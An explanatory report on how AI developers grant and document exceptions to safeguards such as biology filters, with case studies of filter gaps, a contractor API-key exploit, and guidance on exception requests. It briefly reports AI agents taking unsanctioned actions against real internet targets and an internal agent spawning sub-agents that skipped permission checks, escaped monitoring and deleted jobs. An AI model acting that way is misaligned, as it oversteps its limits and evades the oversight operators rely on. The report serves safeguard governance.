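# Formal Risk Acceptance and Exceptions for Weakened AI Safeguards

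## What it means to accept a risk and grant an exception

Organizations that run AI systems use safeguards to make misuse and failure less likely or less harmful. Sometimes an organization decides to switch off, loosen or postpone a safeguard for a particular customer, team or release. If someone with authority makes that decision openly and writes it down, it is called an exception, and whoever signs it accepts the added risk. The US government has used such procedures in computer security since the 1980s, and AI developers have adopted parts of them much more recently.

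In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher describes answering the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the work as sensitive and limited their help, so the researcher turned to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, which helped design the vaccine components. Suppose the researcher's laboratory had instead asked one of the two American developers to lift its filter.

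### The basic terms

The filter is the safeguard, a word AI developers use mainly for measures against misuse, though it also fits measures against accidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body, uses it in the first sense. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how one such filter works. A classifier (a smaller model that screens requests and answers) checks what users ask the company's Fable 5 model. When it detects biology in a blocked category, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which has weaker biological abilities.

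Vaccine work trips these filters because it overlaps with work that could cause harm. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they hope to protect against. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, writes in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) that a tool that predicts how deadly an emerging virus is, or how readily it spreads, could also help someone design a more harmful variant. The laboratory therefore cannot simply report a malfunction, because the filter may have worked correctly given only the text of the request.

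If the developer agrees to help, it grants an exception, which is a recorded decision that lets the laboratory depart from the rule while the rule still binds everyone else. An exemption, in the narrower sense, takes certain users or traffic out of an AI filter. A waiver is an exception under a regime that uses that name, such as the US government's rule for high-impact AI. Anthropic now has a standing channel for exception requests, the Life Sciences Verification Program, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page directs researchers there.

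The developer will normally add other safeguards when it grants an exception. It might check that the laboratory is a genuine institution with sound information security, monitor how the account uses the model, and look out for leaked API keys, the credentials that let software call the model. These are compensating controls, meant to replace the protection that the exception removes. Under a draft glossary from NIST, the US standards agency, hosted on the wiki of the security nonprofit OWASP (*NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix B*), they must provide "equivalent or comparable protection". Anthropic's policy has much the same test for trusted users, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

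It is hard to establish that monitoring is equivalent to a filter, because a filter stops an answer before anyone reads it, whereas with monitoring the developer often learns only afterwards that someone has read it. Anthropic assumes in its threat model that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give monitoring time to work. Monitoring may not work in time if a handful of answers is enough, and Anthropic concedes that its protection is generally lower against threats that need only a little guidance.

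Some risk remains even so, because a thief could steal the laboratory's key or a member of staff could misuse it. NIST calls the portion left after security measures are in place *residual risk*. It exists under the ordinary rule as well. Anthropic expected in 2025 that, even with its filters on, highly effective, publicly known "universal jailbreaks" (tricks that defeat a safeguard across a whole subject) would be available about one day in every five to ten, or less often. The relevant quantity for the laboratory's request is therefore how much more risk remains with the filter off and the substitutes on.

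Risk acceptance is an authorized person's decision to proceed while a known risk remains. Under NIST's catalog of security controls, as reproduced in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, senior officials "explicitly accept the risk" of running a system. A German federal standard quoted by Unified Compliance requires management to approve the residual risk in a traceable way. It adds that an organization should ideally accept only low risks, but that this is not always appropriate.

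Exceptions and risk acceptances often appear on the same form, but they are separate. A developer that launches a fully compliant model needs no exception, but it still accepts the risk on days when a jailbreak is circulating. If a developer lifts a filter under an exception and replaces it with truly equivalent controls, it accepts no extra risk, at least on paper.

Someone also has to answer for the consequences if the key leaks. This person is the risk owner, whom *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes as personally responsible for managing a particular risk. In the laboratory's case, the sensible choice is the executive in charge of preventing biological misuse, not the account manager who wants to keep the customer.

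### What developers weaken

Biology filters are the most visible example, but the same kind of decision arises for at least five sorts of safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it does | What weakening it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Block or reroute forbidden requests and answers | One customer's traffic skips the classifier |
| Monitoring and logging | Detect misuse and keep the evidence | The developer stops storing a customer's conversations |
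| Access limits | Control who can use which model, and from where | A team gets a restricted model before vetting ends |
| Tests required before release | Find dangerous abilities and gaps in other safeguards | A model ships with one test unfinished |
| Security of model weights | Keeps thieves from copying the learned numbers that make up the model | A partner hosts the weights on a less protected system |

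These safeguards depend on one another. Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker will exploit a trusted user's exemption because it vets those users, continues to monitor them, watches for leaked keys and sets security requirements for customers. If another department later agrees, for privacy reasons, to stop logging the laboratory's traffic, it removes the compensating control that the filter exception depends on, and quite possibly neither form mentions the other. Even more safeguards depend on weight security, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any filter or monitor.

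### Four routes to a weaker safeguard

A recorded exception is only one way the laboratory could end up with fewer restrictions. The developer could also change the rule, relabel the system, or let somebody alter a setting without telling anyone.

An amendment changes the rule itself. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the principles behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's testing, this cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. A patient asking about lab results no longer needs special treatment, because the rule no longer covers the question. Virology stayed blocked, so the vaccine laboratory would still have to apply. Amendments can be much smaller. In May 2025 Anthropic revised a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, to remove sophisticated insiders from the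 scope of its standard for protecting model weights. The earlier footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

Sometimes it is better to amend the rule than to grant exceptions to it. If forty laboratories need the same exception for the same reason, the developer has probably set the rule's limits in the wrong place.

Reclassification leaves the rule unchanged but moves the system into a category the rule doesn't cover. Under the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Computer Security Certification and Accreditation* (1983), the sensitivity of a government computer application determined whether it needed formal approval, how senior the approving official had to be and how closely evaluators examined it. An agency could avoid much of this scrutiny by moving an application into a lower category. Capability thresholds allow something similar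 in AI. Anthropic's stricter safeguards cover models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models for which the company has not ruled this out. If the company later rules it out for a model, the safeguards are no longer required. That finding may be correct, but it is a technical result, so nobody has to formally accept a risk.

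A safeguard can also be weakened without any record, as when an engineer adds the laboratory to a list of test accounts to close a support ticket and this turns the filter off. An outage can create the same exposure without anyone making a decision. Anthropic wrote that it would consider a period when its output filters fail and harmful questions get answered worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available. The opportunity for undocumented changes may be greatest with models used inside a company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases, and that some researchers suspect developers largely lack internal governance for decisions about internal use.

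The recorded exception is the only one of the four routes that leaves a specific decision someone can review and end separately. The National Bureau of Standards printed a sample statement that shows what such a decision needs. In it, the official names the application and the dated evaluation, weighs "the remaining residual risks against operational requirement", lists restrictions and corrective actions, then signs and dates the page. A reviewer can check whether each item still holds. If any does not, ending the exception puts the laboratory back under the original rule, which was never withdrawn.

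Weakening a safeguard without a formal exception makes the decision harder to review or reverse. A reviewer can object to an amendment to the rule, especially a published one, but can undo it only by changing the rule again for everyone. If the system is reclassified, it counts as compliant and does not appear on the list of exceptions an auditor would request. If the change is not recorded, an auditor has to discover the setting before anyone can discuss it.

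The Bureau attributed the procedure's real benefits to the checks, awareness and management control around the statement, so the signature itself does not provide the protection. An exception that nobody reviews again is not much better than the engineer's unannounced edit.

### Where the practice comes from

The 1983 guideline divided approval into certification, a technical evaluation of how well a system met its security requirements, and accreditation, a manager's authorization to run it. Specialists could thus report flaws without having to decide whether the agency could accept them. Instead of fully approving or rejecting a system, the manager could, for example, limit it to less sensitive data, confine it to sites with compensating controls, or approve it conditionally for a "shakedown" period. Government policy required a new certification at least every three years, and a serious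 violation could force one sooner. US defense guidance from 1994, part of *The Rainbow Books*, described the manager's approval as "formal acceptance of responsibility for operating at a given level of risk".

NIST, the Bureau's successor, later replaced the guideline with Special Publication 800-37, and the government formally withdrew the guideline in February 2005. By the time of NIST's *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems* (2010), the accepted term was "authorization to operate", which also appears in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). The substance barely changed from the older definition of accreditation preserved in Howard's *Glossary*, in which a senior official authorizes operation and explicitly accepts the risk. Under the 2010 edition, agencies may not waive the binding federal standards,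 but they have flexibility in how they apply NIST's more detailed guidance. The authorizing official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Banking developed a similar practice. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on the risks of banks' quantitative models. The guidance was built around validation, an independent check that a model works as intended and that its limits are known. This raised the question of what a bank may do with a model before validation is complete.

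### Whether to allow exceptions at all

The Lassa researcher's experience is a good argument against refusing every request, even though doing so would spare a developer all this trouble. Two models restricted their help, the work went ahead on a third, and the developers of the first two lost any influence over it. This is one person's account and does not settle whether the refusals were wrong, but the underlying problem is general. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which introduces a test of how models handle risky biology, found that models vary hugely in what they refuse. It warned that strong safeguards on some models offer little practical security if capable, permissive models are available for download.

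Anthropic also argues that fewer people have a reason to look for jailbreaks when legitimate users can apply for exceptions. This is plausible, but the company gives no measurement of the effect. Exceptions also let the developer know who has the tool and oversee how they use it, which NTI counts among the main benefits of managed access.

Strict safeguards also block useful work. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a cautious filter stops requests for help with that kind of work. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a subscriber of about three years complains that ordinary academic biomedical work is being blocked. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing that this would frustrate biologists. It says the alternative was to delay the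 model for everyone by weeks or months. An exception process makes such a strict launch easier to tolerate.

Granting exceptions could also make a bad filter easier to tolerate. SecureBio found that refusing too little and refusing too much do not trade off one for one, so a model can become safer without turning away more legitimate work. A better filter would make some exceptions unnecessary, but a developer that quietly exempts the customers who complain most may feel less pressure to build one.

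The main objection to exceptions is that each one sets a precedent. Once one vaccine laboratory has unfiltered access, the next laboratory with similar credentials has a strong claim to it, and the developer has to justify a refusal instead of just pointing to the rule. Small individual risks can also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each exempt customer has a 1% chance per year of leaking its key, independently of the others. The developer can probably accept that risk for one customer. With fifty, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, even though each customer considered alone has only a 1% risk per year.

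Developers are poorly equipped to notice when accepted risks add up. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers tend to accept risks one at a time under their safety frameworks, which often omit or only imply how to judge the total. Campos and colleagues warn that unless an organization defines a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, risk can keep rising as capabilities grow and mitigations become less adequate.

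Exceptions also attract people who should not have them. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for black markets in API keys from exempt organizations, which suggests it thinks such keys might be valuable. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company cut off a group in 2026 that had evaded its geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of its work. Anthropic does not know whether the group intended harm. Intent is hard to judge because a real laboratory and a fake one can send the same request.

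Exceptions are also hard to take back. The National Bureau of Standards observed that flaws in systems already in operation are hard to fix for similar reasons. People resist losing a capability they have, and by some estimates a change costs at least thirty times as much once a system is running. Years without an incident also begin to look like proof that the flaw is harmless. The Bureau allowed that they sometimes are, but warned that for many flaws a single exploitation could be disastrous. A laboratory that has built two years of research on unfiltered access will make all of these arguments, mostly sincerely.

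The strength of the case for exceptions depends on the safeguard. It is fairly strong for a filter, because a blocked scientist can easily switch to a rival model. It is much weaker for weight security or pre-release tests, because outside users rarely need those safeguards lifted to do their work. Requests to relax them are more likely to come from the developer's own staff or partners, who have to argue mostly from cost and delay.

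## Exempting users and internal channels from AI filters

Exempting someone from a filter can be as simple as changing a setting on an account or a stream of traffic. The rest of the procedure is meant to ensure that only the right people get the exemption and that someone notices if they misuse it. Anthropic has published a fair amount about how it manages exemptions for customers. It has also disclosed that an internal setting lifted its biology filter for eleven months for about 50,000 people it had not vetted.

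### How Anthropic exempts a customer

Anthropic outlined its approach in October 2024, while it was still developing the filters. It planned to vet prospective partners for their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use, and it expected this vetting to be the compensating control whenever it adjusted a safeguard for a partner. The filters went live in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the procedure the company had settled on by then.

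The customer needs a legitimate business reason for unfiltered access. Few customers probably had one at first, because the filter covered only biological weapons. Anthropic then checks by hand that the customer is a genuine organization, has basic security measures and has followed Anthropic's usage policy. It offered exemptions only to organizations it already had a relationship with, so a vaccine laboratory that had never used Claude would presumably have had to use it with the filter on for a while before applying.

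The security check matters because anyone who holds an exempt customer's API key can use the exemption. Anthropic considers both attackers who pass the vetting as trusted customers and attackers who steal the key of a customer that has passed. Even perfect vetting of a customer's purpose would not prevent key theft.

Anthropic gives approved customers "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions". When a classifier detects a forbidden request, it can take actions such as blocking the answer, recording the event or alerting a reviewer. A narrow exemption could turn off the blocking but keep the recording, which would preserve evidence for a later investigation.

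Anthropic's offline monitoring of exempt customers can be more accurate than the live classifiers because it doesn't delay responses, but it can cover only the data that the company's retention and privacy rules allow. Anthropic reserves the right to switch the live classifiers back on if it identifies possible misuse or use outside the agreed scope, so revoking an exemption depends on the monitoring detecting such use.

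Anthropic's policy suggests meeting its equivalence test with a combination of vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response. The policy sets no numerical threshold for equivalence, and Anthropic says it cannot confidently quantify the underlying risk, so someone has to judge whether the measures are good enough.

The company's tests of its filters suggest that an exemption would spare an attacker the work of getting past them and usually give more detailed answers. In a public contest on earlier classifiers, which guarded against chemical weapons, 339 people got past the filter on the first question. Only four obtained answers to all eight, and they needed an average of about 50 hours each. The answers people obtained were also usually less detailed than those of an unfiltered model. On one question, successful jailbreaks scored an average of 6.0 for useful detail,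 against 9.6 for the unfiltered model.

### When the exempt user is an agent

Vetting covers people and organizations, but an exempt customer may give its access to an AI agent that browses the internet and acts on its own. An attacker could then try prompt injection, planting text that the agent reads and mistakes for instructions. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's regular public assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, considers whether someone could hijack an exempt agent this way for work related to biological weapons. It rates it extremely unlikely that an attacker would get significant help by this route.

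One of Anthropic's reasons is economic, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. Anyone who could reliably hijack agents would already have a strong financial incentive to do it for free computing on ordinary tasks, yet no large operation of that kind seems to have succeeded. This argument is reasonable for attacks at scale but weaker for an attacker who needs only one exempt agent and doesn't care about profit.

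An exempt agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested several models on one cybersecurity challenge, with normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately granted. In ten of 122 runs, the models took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet. According to ai.rud.is, there were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Customer vetting would not have prevented this, because the Institute is a legitimate organization with a good reason to ask for fewer safeguards. The incidents are relevant to how broad an exemption should be, particularly whether someone who needs the filter off also needs the agent connected to the open internet.

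Anthropic responded by asking every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* from the end of August 2026.

### One model under two names

By 2026 Anthropic was also offering different levels of filtering as separate products. According to ai.rud.is, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable's classifiers block more. Anthropic had concluded before release that the model was a significant advance in offensive hacking ability. It delayed general release until Fable's safeguards were ready, and limited Mythos to invited participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software.

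Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable's retrained biology filter still bars toxicology and virology. Scientists in those fields therefore have a reason to apply.

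Selling the less filtered version under its own name lets customers know what they are getting, and the developer can test and document one standard configuration instead of many individual ones. But it also makes exemptions harder to count. As with reclassification, a laboratory that uses Mythos counts as compliant, so a list of customers exempted from Fable's filter could leave it out. Auditors should ask for both that list and a list of Mythos customers.

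### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI relies more on verifying individuals. At its launch in February 2026, Trusted Access for Cyber let individual users verify their identity to reduce refusals on security work, and companies could ask their OpenAI representative to enrol a whole team. Researchers who needed a still more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only tier. The usage rules still forbade malware and unauthorized testing. For biology, OpenAI announced a special access programme with GPT-5 in August 2025 that offered vetted life-science customers a less restricted version of the model. Identity checks let a developer admit far more people than manual vetting of organizations does, but a verified identity is weak evidence of what a user intends to do.

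Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud described separate applications for changing filtering and monitoring. A customer that wanted to turn off the content filters had to apply for modified content filtering. To stop Microsoft from storing its prompts and answers for abuse detection, a customer had to apply for modified abuse monitoring. Approval for modified abuse monitoring also ended human review, because reviewers no longer had stored content to read. The customer could confirm the change in its account, where an attribute showed that content logging was off.

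If customers apply separately to remove the filter and to turn off logging, the approver can refuse one request because of the other. For example, an approver who knows that a customer has no filter can insist on keeping its logs. This works only if the approver looks at both requests, because a customer granted both has neither the filter nor the monitoring that might replace it.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving in the opposite direction on storage, towards keeping data from the use of its most capable models for 30 days. The company argues that hacking campaigns and weapons work can consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. It has also seen attackers use stolen keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Customers whose current agreements prevent Anthropic from storing anything will probably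 object.

All three companies have published much more about what applicants must do than about how the companies decide. When Anthropic described its access controls in 2025, it did not say who approves an exemption, how long it lasts or how many customers have one. It gave no review date for individual exemptions, but promised to reassess its safeguards as a whole at least once a year. That review might not reveal that a laboratory still has the filter off after finishing its project. Anthropic also gave its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, 30 days to investigate and correct any change that could materially weaken its safety argument. OpenAI's launch announcement and Microsoft's 2025 documentation do not appear to include a named approver, a standard end date or a count of approved customers either. Both companies may have changed their terms since.

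An outsider can therefore check that these companies have an application process, but not how often they refuse, or whether exemptions ever end.

### The channel nobody had exempted

AI developers pay large numbers of people to converse with their models and rate the answers, and train on the results. Anthropic hires many of these people through outside vendors. It first deployed models with biology classifiers that block content in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers blocked nothing from its human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the fullest press account of the disclosure.

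The cause was a traffic setting, called a flag, that Anthropic meant only for internal use, but the feedback traffic also carried it. The flag switched off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers would have detected, so no reviewer received an alert. The conversations were retained, at least in part, but someone would have had to go back and search them.

The filter had never worked on this channel, so an alarm for a sudden fall in blocked requests would have detected nothing. The flag also suppressed the records, so nobody could have told from an empty log for the feedback platforms whether the contractors were behaving well or the filter was off.

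Set beside the procedure for customers, the arrangement had almost none of the same protections.

| | Vetted customer, under the 2025 procedure | Human-feedback contractors, May 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked the users | Anthropic, by hand | Outside vendors only |
| What the setting lifted | Certain classifier actions | All blocking by the biology classifiers |
| What monitoring remained | Continued monitoring of use | No record of classifier flags and no alerts to reviewers |
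| What could end it | Anthropic switches the filter back on if it sees misuse | Somebody discovers the flag |

Anthropic writes that many vendors lacked screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", which appears to be its label for the less well-resourced attackers in its threat models. In a footnote reported by The Next Web, it adds that an attacker could probably have been hired by one of the vendors before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to make the model misbehave. The vast majority of the 50,000 could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

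In 2025, Anthropic expected a public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in five. By comparison, the biology filter on the feedback platforms was off every day for about eleven months. In Anthropic's favour, far fewer people could exploit this gap than could use a jailbreak posted online, but those who could needed no skill.

Anthropic had commitments that might have led it to the problem. In May 2025 it promised to inventory its deployed models across the products and channels through which people reach them, and to test whether its safeguards worked consistently across its product surfaces, but a platform for contractors is easy to leave off a list of products. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was still open, listed manual vetting of exempt users among the company's protections. That may well have been accurate for customers, but Anthropic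 now concedes that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The assessment therefore left out what was probably by far the largest group of people working without the filter.

### What the review found

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5, one of its own models, search everything the contractors had typed during the period and flag harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, leaving 62 others.

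Staff read all 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concludes that the gap very probably did not increase real-world risk. It cites both the review and the fact that most of the conversations were short, whereas its threat model assumes sustained help.

This is real evidence, because most of the 50,000 were presumably there to do paid work, and a crude attempt to get help with a weapon would probably have stood out to a model searching for such attempts. Still, the review shows more clearly that Anthropic found no misuse than that none occurred.

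The treatment of the red-teaming transcripts is the weakest part. If 62 of the 440 transcripts were something else, 378 came from red-teaming, and staff read 30 of those. By Anthropic's account, an attacker could plausibly have gained access through a red-teaming job, which would also have given them an excellent excuse to ask about weapons. If one of the 378 had been a real attempt, a random sample of 30 would have missed it about 92% of the time. If ten had been real, the sample would have missed all of them about 43% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have been tedious but feasible for a company of Anthropic's size. Even then, staff might not have been able to tell a real attempt from a convincing exercise.

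The shortness of the conversations is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a person could spread a project over many of them. The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each over the period, so some of them clearly used the models long enough to fit Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic argues, in defending longer data retention, that requests which look harmless individually can form a dangerous series. A search that judges transcripts one by one can miss such a series. To find it, Anthropic would have to group the transcripts by user and read them together.

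How much Sonnet 5 missed is also unknown, because the count includes only the transcripts it flagged. The red-teaming exercises contain deliberately harmful requests, and the share of these that Sonnet 5 caught would give a rough detection rate. A careful attacker, though, would probably be harder to catch than a contractor doing an exercise.

A later search also depends on what the company kept. According to ai.rud.is, the review covered retained transcripts. If Anthropic had deleted the conversations along with the classifier flags, it could not have reviewed anything. A search can also only reveal harm that the filter might have prevented. If staff had found a serious case from June 2025, the person responsible would already have had most of a year to act.

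Nobody outside Anthropic is publicly known to have checked the review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the risk reports but had not done so when the August edition appeared.

### The corrected rating

In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone produce known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its rating of the February risk to low because it had learned that one of its protections had been missing on a large channel. The models themselves had not changed. Developers should explain deviations like this one to readers of such reports, and their wider safety rules should include this duty.

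Anthropic says the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, thezvi would consider it quite likely that they had found a route around them rather than a prompt that fooled them. In a similar case, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

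Anthropic says it published the failure partly so that other developers would look for the same gap. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from a rival. The others may have no such gaps, but it is just as possible that they haven't looked or haven't told anyone.

### The contractors' key

Anthropic learned of a separate problem with the feedback platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, which they used to access models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks. For roughly two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, which was running on the platform with no blocking classifiers for biology.

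Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It says nobody obtained model weights or customer data, or breached its core networks. The company reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors probably did not use the key for biological weapons, and would worry much more about someone copying the model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

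In this case the contractors knew they were bypassing a restriction. During the eleven-month gap they didn't have to, because their work already gave them access without the filter. But the two failures made each other worse. A stolen key is much more dangerous if it gives access to an unfiltered channel, which is the threat Anthropic monitors its exempt customers for. The fast response helped only after the tip arrived, and whether anyone misused the access in the weeks before that depended on the contractors' intentions.

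### Settings that act as exceptions

The internal-use flag exempted people from the filter without any of the paperwork for an exemption. It may have begun as a sensible decision, since a developer's own researchers often need to see what a model does without its filter. But the flag was then extended to contractors, for whom nobody had made that decision. Because no one had to request an exemption for them, no one was responsible for asking whether 50,000 outsiders should have one.

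The August report describes a similar incident involving permissions and monitoring. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use or monitoring it automatically. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks and also escaped monitoring, and one of them deleted many other jobs. As ai.rud.is points out, the deletion revealed the agents. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

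Someone presumably wrote the old instructions for a good reason, in a setting where skipping the checks did little harm. They remained in force after circumstances changed. A written exception can also become outdated, but it at least gives a reviewer a name and a stated purpose to start from.

Internal monitoring would not reliably have caught such cases. Anthropic's monitors cover the most common agent tools fairly well, but they sample only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use. The company also admits that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, each of which could create another unrecorded exception. It understandably leaves the details out of the public version of its report.

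These cases suggest some defences. The setting that turns off a filter's blocking should not also be able to turn off its logging. If Anthropic had kept the two separate, its reviewers could have seen flagged conversations from the feedback platforms in the first weeks. A developer can also send harmless test requests, written to trigger the filter, through every channel that reaches a model, including those for contractors and staff. A test request that is not blocked reveals a missing filter even if the logs show nothing, and the developer can then check the result against its list of approved exceptions.

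Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls would also have to cover traffic from vendors' platforms, because most of the people who lacked the biology filter for eleven months were not employees.

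## What a request for an exception must show

Anyone who wants an exception should have to justify it in a written request. AI developers have published little about what they expect in one, but other industries have detailed models. The *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists what applicants must supply. Power companies that cannot meet a cybersecurity rule follow *Appendix 4D to the Rules of Procedure* (2016) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Businesses that handle payment cards follow the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) from PCI SSC, the card industry's standards council.

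NERC puts the burden of justifying an exception on the applicant. In guidance from June 2026, PCI SSC adds that the documents should not depend on unwritten context. Suppose the vaccine laboratory asks a developer to replace the biology filter with logging and later review for 200 of the laboratory's staff. A reviewer who has never spoken to the laboratory should be able to judge the request from the documents alone.

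### The contents of the request

A request must first identify the exact rule it seeks an exception from. The FAA asks for the specific section of the regulations, and by that standard "the biology filter" would be too vague. If the laboratory names the classifier and the action it wants lifted, such as blocking, the developer is less likely to turn off the logging as well, as Anthropic's internal flag did. The developer also has to decide beforehand which rules allow exceptions, as NERC does with a list on its website. An AI developer could leave weight security off its list, so that no one could request an exception to it.

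The request must also state its scope. NERC asks for the category, identifier and location of each piece of equipment. A power company can cover several pieces with one request only if they share the same reason, compensating measures and proposed end date. Under a similar rule, the laboratory's virologists could not share a request with office staff whose only reason is inconvenience.

The scope should also state the model and the setting. According to Microsoft's *Limited access*, any customer can adjust how severe content must be before the filter acts, but needs approval to turn the filter partly or fully off. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an exemption that gives approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics, while the models still refuse to help with weapons.

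The reason is where the three industries differ most. PCI SSC accepts only a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint. O'Connor and Bloomfield, in *All About INFI*, a set of slides from the council, reject pleasing customers and poor planning as reasons. A team that started its pre-release tests too late could not cite the launch date. NERC is more lenient, and its six grounds include scarce equipment and costs that far exceed the benefit. (US agencies that want a waiver for high-impact AI have legal grounds of their own to meet.)

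The vaccine laboratory would struggle to meet the card industry's test, since nothing prevents the developer from leaving the filter on. The FAA's test suits it better. An applicant to the FAA has to explain how the exemption would benefit the public and why it would not reduce safety. The laboratory can easily argue that the public would benefit, but it is much harder to argue that safety would not be reduced.

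None of the three bodies has a separate entry for alternatives already tried. An AI developer should add one, because filters change quickly and an exception request can be out of date within months. The laboratory could attach a sample of its blocked requests and the answers from the weaker model that handles them. If most of those answers are good enough, the exemption can cover only the few tasks where they are not.

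The entry on risk needs two estimates, one with the filter on and one with the filter off and the substitutes running. The entry on compensating controls explains what each substitute does and when it starts. NERC accepts an estimated completion date if the work is still under way. An AI developer rarely needs to give an estimated date, because it can leave the filter on until the reviewers are ready.

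The request should also list the conditions that would end the exception early. For example, PCI SSC lets a shop keep an old payment terminal that uses an outdated encryption protocol as long as no known attack works against it. If someone finds an attack that does, the shop must update the terminal immediately. For the laboratory, such conditions might be a leaked key, a missed review or a change in the purpose of the research.

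The conditions work only if the developer hears about such events. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a customer to report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours and to tell OpenAI if anything material in its application changes. NERC likewise requires a new report when the underlying facts change. That duty matters more at NERC because NERC can approve an exception with no end date.

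Last, the request must include a plan to return to the rule. PCI SSC requires one from companies that process connections from the old terminals. The company describes where it still uses the old protocols, what data they carry, the results of its risk assessment, and how it watches for new vulnerabilities. It also explains how it keeps the old protocols out of new systems and outlines the project to replace them. Anthropic would have benefited from the part about new systems, since its flag spread to a platform it was never meant for. The plan's weakness is that it only requires replacement "at a future date". The laboratory should instead name an event, such as the end of the vaccine project or the release of a filter that can distinguish its work from an attacker's.

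### Testing a substitute for the filter

PCI SSC writes that a compensating control has to meet the intent and rigor of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defense. O'Connor and Bloomfield illustrate this with an invented rule that staff must cycle to work five days a week to limit air pollution. A company that runs a shuttle bus in bad weather complies through a compensating control, because the bus serves roughly the same purpose despite being nothing like a bicycle, but an employee who rides a quad bike does not comply.

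A biology filter is meant to keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it. Logging and later review can serve that purpose only if reviewers act in time, so the request should specify how soon someone reads the logs. If reviewers read them once a week, a user who asks 100 questions a day could get 700 answers before anyone looks. The developer should keep blocking any topic where a single answer could do serious damage.

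A laboratory that offers review as its substitute should say whether people or only software will do it, because Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

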